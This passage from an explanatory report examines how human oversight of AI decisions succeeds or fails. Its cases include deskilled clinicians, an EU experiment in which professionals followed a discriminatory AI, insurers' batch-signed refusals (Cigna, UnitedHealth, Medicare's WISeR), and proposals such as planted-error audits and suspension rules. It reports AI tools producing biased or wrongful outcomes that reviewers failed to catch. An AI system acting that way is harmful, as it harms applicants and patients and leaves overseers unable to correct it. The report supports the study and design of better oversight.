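Both studies measured how well doctors work without AI, not whether they notice its mistakes. In colonoscopy the two skills are closely related, because to catch the AI's mistake, a doctor has to see a growth it failed to mark. If a loss of skill reduced the share of errors a supervisor corrects from 60% to 48%, the break-even point in the earlier example would rise from 3.2% to 4%. Review would then stop being useful sooner, even if the AI hadn't improved.

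Supervisors can also fail to use skills they still have. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced software developers who oversee AI coding agents. Some assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, or that the agent will follow its plan. Developers who have to approve one step after another can also suffer "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

### Do overseers correct discrimination?

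The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

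The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. The first had no AI, and the second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

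The professionals often overruled the AI. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though they would have earned more by always agreeing with it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The professionals didn't overrule the AI mainly when it discriminated, and some of their overrides of the fair AI reflected their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant. In the formula, frequent overrides don't help if *f* is as high as *d*.

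The experiment gave people little reason to correct the discrimination. Following the generic AI paid well, and nobody faced a lawsuit or a complaint from a rejected applicant. Real employers face these risks, so their staff might be more careful. But the 13 participants interviewed afterwards tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary, from EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

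Discrimination is also harder to catch than a misread heart sound, because a single decision rarely reveals it. A bank clerk who sees the AI prefer a man to a woman can't tell whether the man was the better applicant or the AI was biased. The pattern appears only across hundreds of decisions, so the bank can look for it, but a clerk who reviews one application at a time can't.

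## What makes expert review more than a signature?

Expert review adds more than a signature only if the expert can change the decision, knows the relevant facts, has the time and attention to use them, and wants to get the decision right. For example, in three disputed cases from American health insurance, a clinician formally approves each refusal to pay for care, but critics say that software really makes the decision, or that the reviewers have a financial incentive to refuse.

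### Cigna: fifty refusals in ten seconds

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill. One of its doctors had signed a letter saying the test was not medically necessary. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the same doctor had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

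ProPublica reported, based on internal records and interviews with former staff, that the refusals came from a Cigna system called PXDX. The system checks claims against a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which Cigna accepts them. If a claim doesn't match, the system marks it for refusal, and a doctor signs the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to a doctor who used to work for Cigna, signing a batch of 50 took "all of 10 seconds".

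Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes per claim, it would have taken 15,000 hours, or roughly 45 doctors working full time for those two months.

PXDX is far simpler than modern AI, but a better program wouldn't have made the doctors' review more thorough, because PXDX was partly meant to let them skip it. An ordinary refusal can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million.

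Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the system doesn't deny anyone care, because the reviews happen after treatment. But the patient may still have to pay. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Then an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that 5% of people would appeal.

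ProPublica's findings come from company documents and former staff, and no court has yet ruled on whether they show unlawful conduct. Customers have sued in California, and Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026, according to the industry critic Wendell Potter (Potter (2026), *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*).

### UnitedHealth: who decides when rehabilitation ends?

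A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how long they will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme for older people.

Potter describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care.

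UnitedHealth denies this. In its *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it describes nH Predict as a tool that helps staff plan care. About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. Only a doctor may refuse it, after reviewing that patient's clinical information, and naviHealth has about 122 doctors for this.

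The 90% error rate that people often quote from the nH Predict lawsuit is, Potter explains, the share of appealed refusals that were overturned, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 refusals could include thousands of mistakes or very few, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong, but it does suggest that refusals deserved a closer look than they got.

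The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided whether the nH Predict tool made coverage decisions. The surviving claims are contract claims, based on UnitedHealth policy documents that said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. In March 2026 the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether UnitedHealth designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated and disciplined staff. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code.

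The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The finding doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. Under a timetable from May (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), the case would be ready for trial in December 2027, but in September the judge moved one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

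### Medicare pays companies a share of the savings

The government-run version of Medicare has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026, the government began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Patients there now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine. Private technology companies review the requests, and the government has invited them to use AI.

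The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The rules contain some safeguards. A clinician must review every refusal, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay.

Within three months, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, had written to four of the six companies about problems. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when it should have decided within three days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. CMS also questioned Virtix Health, in Washington, about incomplete letters and its pattern of refusals. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems after a rushed start and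 said they hadn't affected its clinical reviews.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained these records by suing CMS. Cohen (2026) concludes in the group's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the pilot has caused widespread delays and refusals, and cites reports of harm to patients. But Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients once had within about two weeks. Most of this is evidence of poor administration, and it doesn't show how carefully clinicians reviewed the refusals.

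*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal officials say advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs. The pilot seems to reduce the use of the procedures it targets. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study of its first six months. Compared with other states, steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, while untargeted services didn't change significantly. This is a success if the missing procedures were wasteful, but the study didn't assess whether each patient needed one, and some patients may have still been waiting for a decision.

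WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal it. A House committee had approved a spending bill that would have ended its funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that kept the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to stop it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

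Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if, and only if, they meet four conditions:

- *causal power*: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button doesn't allow;
- *epistemic access*: they know enough to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it;
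- *self-control*: they can choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive;
- *fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risk.

The three insurance cases look quite different when judged by these conditions:

| | Cigna's PXDX | nH Predict | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Doctors could presumably decline to sign | Doctors decide, according to UnitedHealth; the tool does, according to the lawsuit | A clinician must review each refusal |
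| Epistemic access | None to the patient's file, according to former staff | Doctors see clinical information, according to UnitedHealth | Unclear |
| Self-control | Very doubtful at 1.2 seconds per claim | Unclear, because doctors' caseloads aren't known | Unclear, though backlogs create pressure |
| Fitting intentions | Doubtful, because monthly scorecards counted cases handled | Doubtful if staff risked discipline for departing from the tool | Doubtful, because companies earn more when Medicare pays less |

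Cigna's system fails most clearly, if ProPublica's account is right. Even a conscientious doctor can't know that a patient had good reason for a test without opening the file. Whether the other two systems fail depends on facts that aren't public. In all three cases, there is also some reason to worry about intentions, and more time and better information wouldn't fix bad ones.

Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. On this view, a Cigna doctor who saw no records would not be responsible for missing what was in them, but could still be responsible for agreeing to sign without looking. Reviewers' own sense of responsibility may also depend on having a real choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker link between their actions and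 a drone crash than participants who had one.

The conditions are a useful checklist, but they don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this open on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. This makes the conditions hard to test. The physicians in the heart-sound study could hear each recording and reject the AI's answer, yet they missed many of its errors. The conditions can't predict who will miss an error if every miss counts as proof that one wasn't met, such as sufficient epistemic access. A hospital therefore also has to measure how its reviewers perform.

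### How many reviewers does it take?

Suppose a hospital's AI system makes 600 decisions a day, and an expert needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 30 hours of expert time a day. If an expert can spend six hours a day on careful review, the hospital needs five experts.

With only two experts, the hospital has 12 hours of review time. They can give each case 72 seconds, or give 240 cases the full three minutes and leave 360 unchecked. Even five experts may not be enough, because some cases take longer. If one case in ten needs 15 minutes, the total rises to 42 hours and the hospital needs seven experts.

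In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) proposes limiting the AI's output so that people can keep up. The proposal includes a hard daily cap on cases, a ban on batch approval, and regular changes of task. Naito recommends changing tasks because people who read AI-written text all day may come to treat its style as normal and stop noticing errors in the usual format. Naito presents the argument for these measures as theoretical. A ban on batch approval would have stopped what ProPublica describes at Cigna, but a doctor could still click through the claims one at a time without reading them.

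A cap of 240 decisions a day would also make the other 360 patients wait. The hospital could hire more experts or send them fewer cases.

Sterz and colleagues describe a method called *conformal prediction*, in which the program gives a set of answers that has at least a fixed chance, such as 95%, of containing the right one. If the set for a rash contains only ringworm, the program goes ahead, but if it contains eczema and psoriasis, a doctor chooses between them. For some tasks, people and programs were more accurate together when the person could choose only from the set. However, the 95% is an average over many patients, and it may not hold if new patients differ from those used to calibrate the program. It also doesn't mean that 95% of the single answers are right, so someone should still check a sample of them.

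### Seeing more than the AI's verdict

More time is of little use to reviewers who can't see the evidence. Van Terheyden won only when someone read his medical record, though that is a single case. There is better evidence from the legal assistant for debt cases, where citations helped reviewers. Access to the source data is therefore one of the better-supported measures. It doesn't guarantee a correct decision, however, since wrong advice came with correct references in the Kenyan newborn unit.

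Reviewers may also read the evidence differently once they know the AI's answer. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees that a program rates a defendant as likely to reoffend, and who may then pay more attention to facts that fit the rating. One remedy is to show the AI's answer only after reviewers have reached their own, but the evidence is mixed, and it didn't help in the heart-sound study. Making people think about a case for a while before they make a final decision seems to reduce the effect somewhat, although they like the system less.

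### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A hospital can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding cases with known mistakes to their work. Suppose it adds 30 such cases to the day's 600, and the reviewers catch 18, or 60%. With so few test cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. With 300 planted cases and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to about 54% to 65%. Reviewing 30 extra cases takes an hour and a half of expert time. The hospital should also include verified correct decisions to see how often reviewers wrongly overturn them.

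Planted mistakes need to resemble those the AI makes, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. The hospital also has to make sure that no planted decision reaches a patient. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which seeing a system's errors in training helped people recognise them later. That supports using planted errors for training, but it doesn't show that planting them in daily work keeps reviewers alert, which is still only a proposal.

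Boredom makes it harder to stay alert. When a system almost always works, people can reasonably turn their attention to other tasks, and if nothing goes wrong for a while, they may fall into what psychologists call *learned carelessness*. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing supervisory jobs, recommends making the work stimulating and giving supervisors some autonomy. Sterz and colleagues warn that people in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel needed.

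### Making it safe to disagree

Records of overrides can show whether reviewers ever disagree with the AI, and whether they were right when they did. But Cigna's monthly scorecards tracked how many PXDX cases each doctor had handled, which gave doctors no credit for finding a wrongful refusal.

Recording overrides can also discourage them. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who must file a report whenever they overrule the system may let a doubtful output through to avoid explaining themselves. A hospital could make this fairer by asking reviewers for a short reason in a random sample of all cases, whether they agreed or disagreed with the system. This seems sensible but, like other ways of recording overrides, it needs testing.

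Reviewers also need protection if they would lose money or their job for disagreeing. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce records that may show how such targets worked in practice. If Potter's account is accurate, a coordinator who thought a patient needed another week had a strong reason to say nothing, despite having the authority to approve it.

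WISeR takes away a company's payment when a patient wins an appeal, which helps only if patients appeal. According to figures Potter cites, people in private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. If patients appealed only 12% of WISeR's wrong refusals, the companies would keep their payment for at least 88% of them. The real share might be lower because people with strong cases may appeal more often, and poor quality scores can also reduce the companies' pay. Still, paying for each review whatever its result would be safer. Medicare already does roughly this with its regular contractors, paying them for the cost of their reviews.

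There is little direct evidence on how well such protections work, but the argument for them is strong because training can't do much for a reviewer who knows the AI is wrong and is afraid to say so.

### When should an AI system lose its permission?

If checks show that an AI system is getting worse, or that its reviewers no longer catch its mistakes, someone must be able to reduce what it may do. Liu and Liu, who proposed the five levels of clinical autonomy, suggest two documents for this.

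An *automation scope of practice* records what the system may do and under what conditions, much as a nurse's scope of practice sets out which treatments a nurse may give. For the rash program, it might allow prescribing antifungal cream to adults when the photograph is clear, and forbid any decision about moles. An *autonomy safety case* explains why the system should have that much authority in this clinic, and gives the evidence and the remaining risks. A trial at a university hospital, for example, might be weak evidence for a rural clinic with older phones and no dermatologist. If the conditions that support the case don't hold, the clinic withholds, downgrades or suspends the system's actions. The rash program might go back to drafting prescriptions for a doctor to approve.

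*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes a procedure for writing a scope of practice. The hospital divides the work into small tasks and assigns each a tier based on its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can check it and how much it depends on a doctor's judgment. It then checks for anything that calls for closer review, such as irreversible harm, and decides who may act on the output and who must supervise. Summarising a record would need light supervision, while a high-stakes diagnosis that is hard to verify would stay with the doctor.

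An AI's permission to act may also need to change even when its software hasn't. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* points out that an unchanged system can become unsuitable as a patient's condition develops. For example, a program that safely renews a diabetes drug for an otherwise healthy patient might have to stop when the patient's kidneys begin to fail. The paper calls for criteria for reducing or ending the AI's authority over that patient.

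All of these schemes are proposals. Liu and Liu illustrate theirs with existing systems and invented scenarios, but say these examples don't establish that delegated action is safe. Utah has adopted a simpler rule of this kind for its acne pilot, where a severe adverse event returns the system to full review.

Random checks can reveal a problem sooner than waiting for a serious injury, but they still take time. Suppose the rash program acts alone on 600 cases a day, and its error rate rises from 2% to 6%. The clinic checks 50 random cases a week and suspends the program if it finds four or more errors. It has about a 35% chance of noticing the decline in any one week, so detection takes nearly three weeks on average, and by then the program will have made around 700 wrong decisions. If the clinic instead checks 200 cases a week and suspends the program at nine or more errors, it has about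 an 85% chance of noticing in the first week. At three minutes a case, that takes 10 hours of expert time a week instead of two and a half. Under either rule, the clinic would suspend a properly working program in about one week out of 50.

Hospitals may not be doing even the smaller check. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of AI in clinical use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. This evidence is too weak to support Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software goes live, because 12 studies are a small sample and a hospital may monitor its AI without describing this in a published study. The review also includes a six-point checklist that covers a system from design to maintenance after launch.
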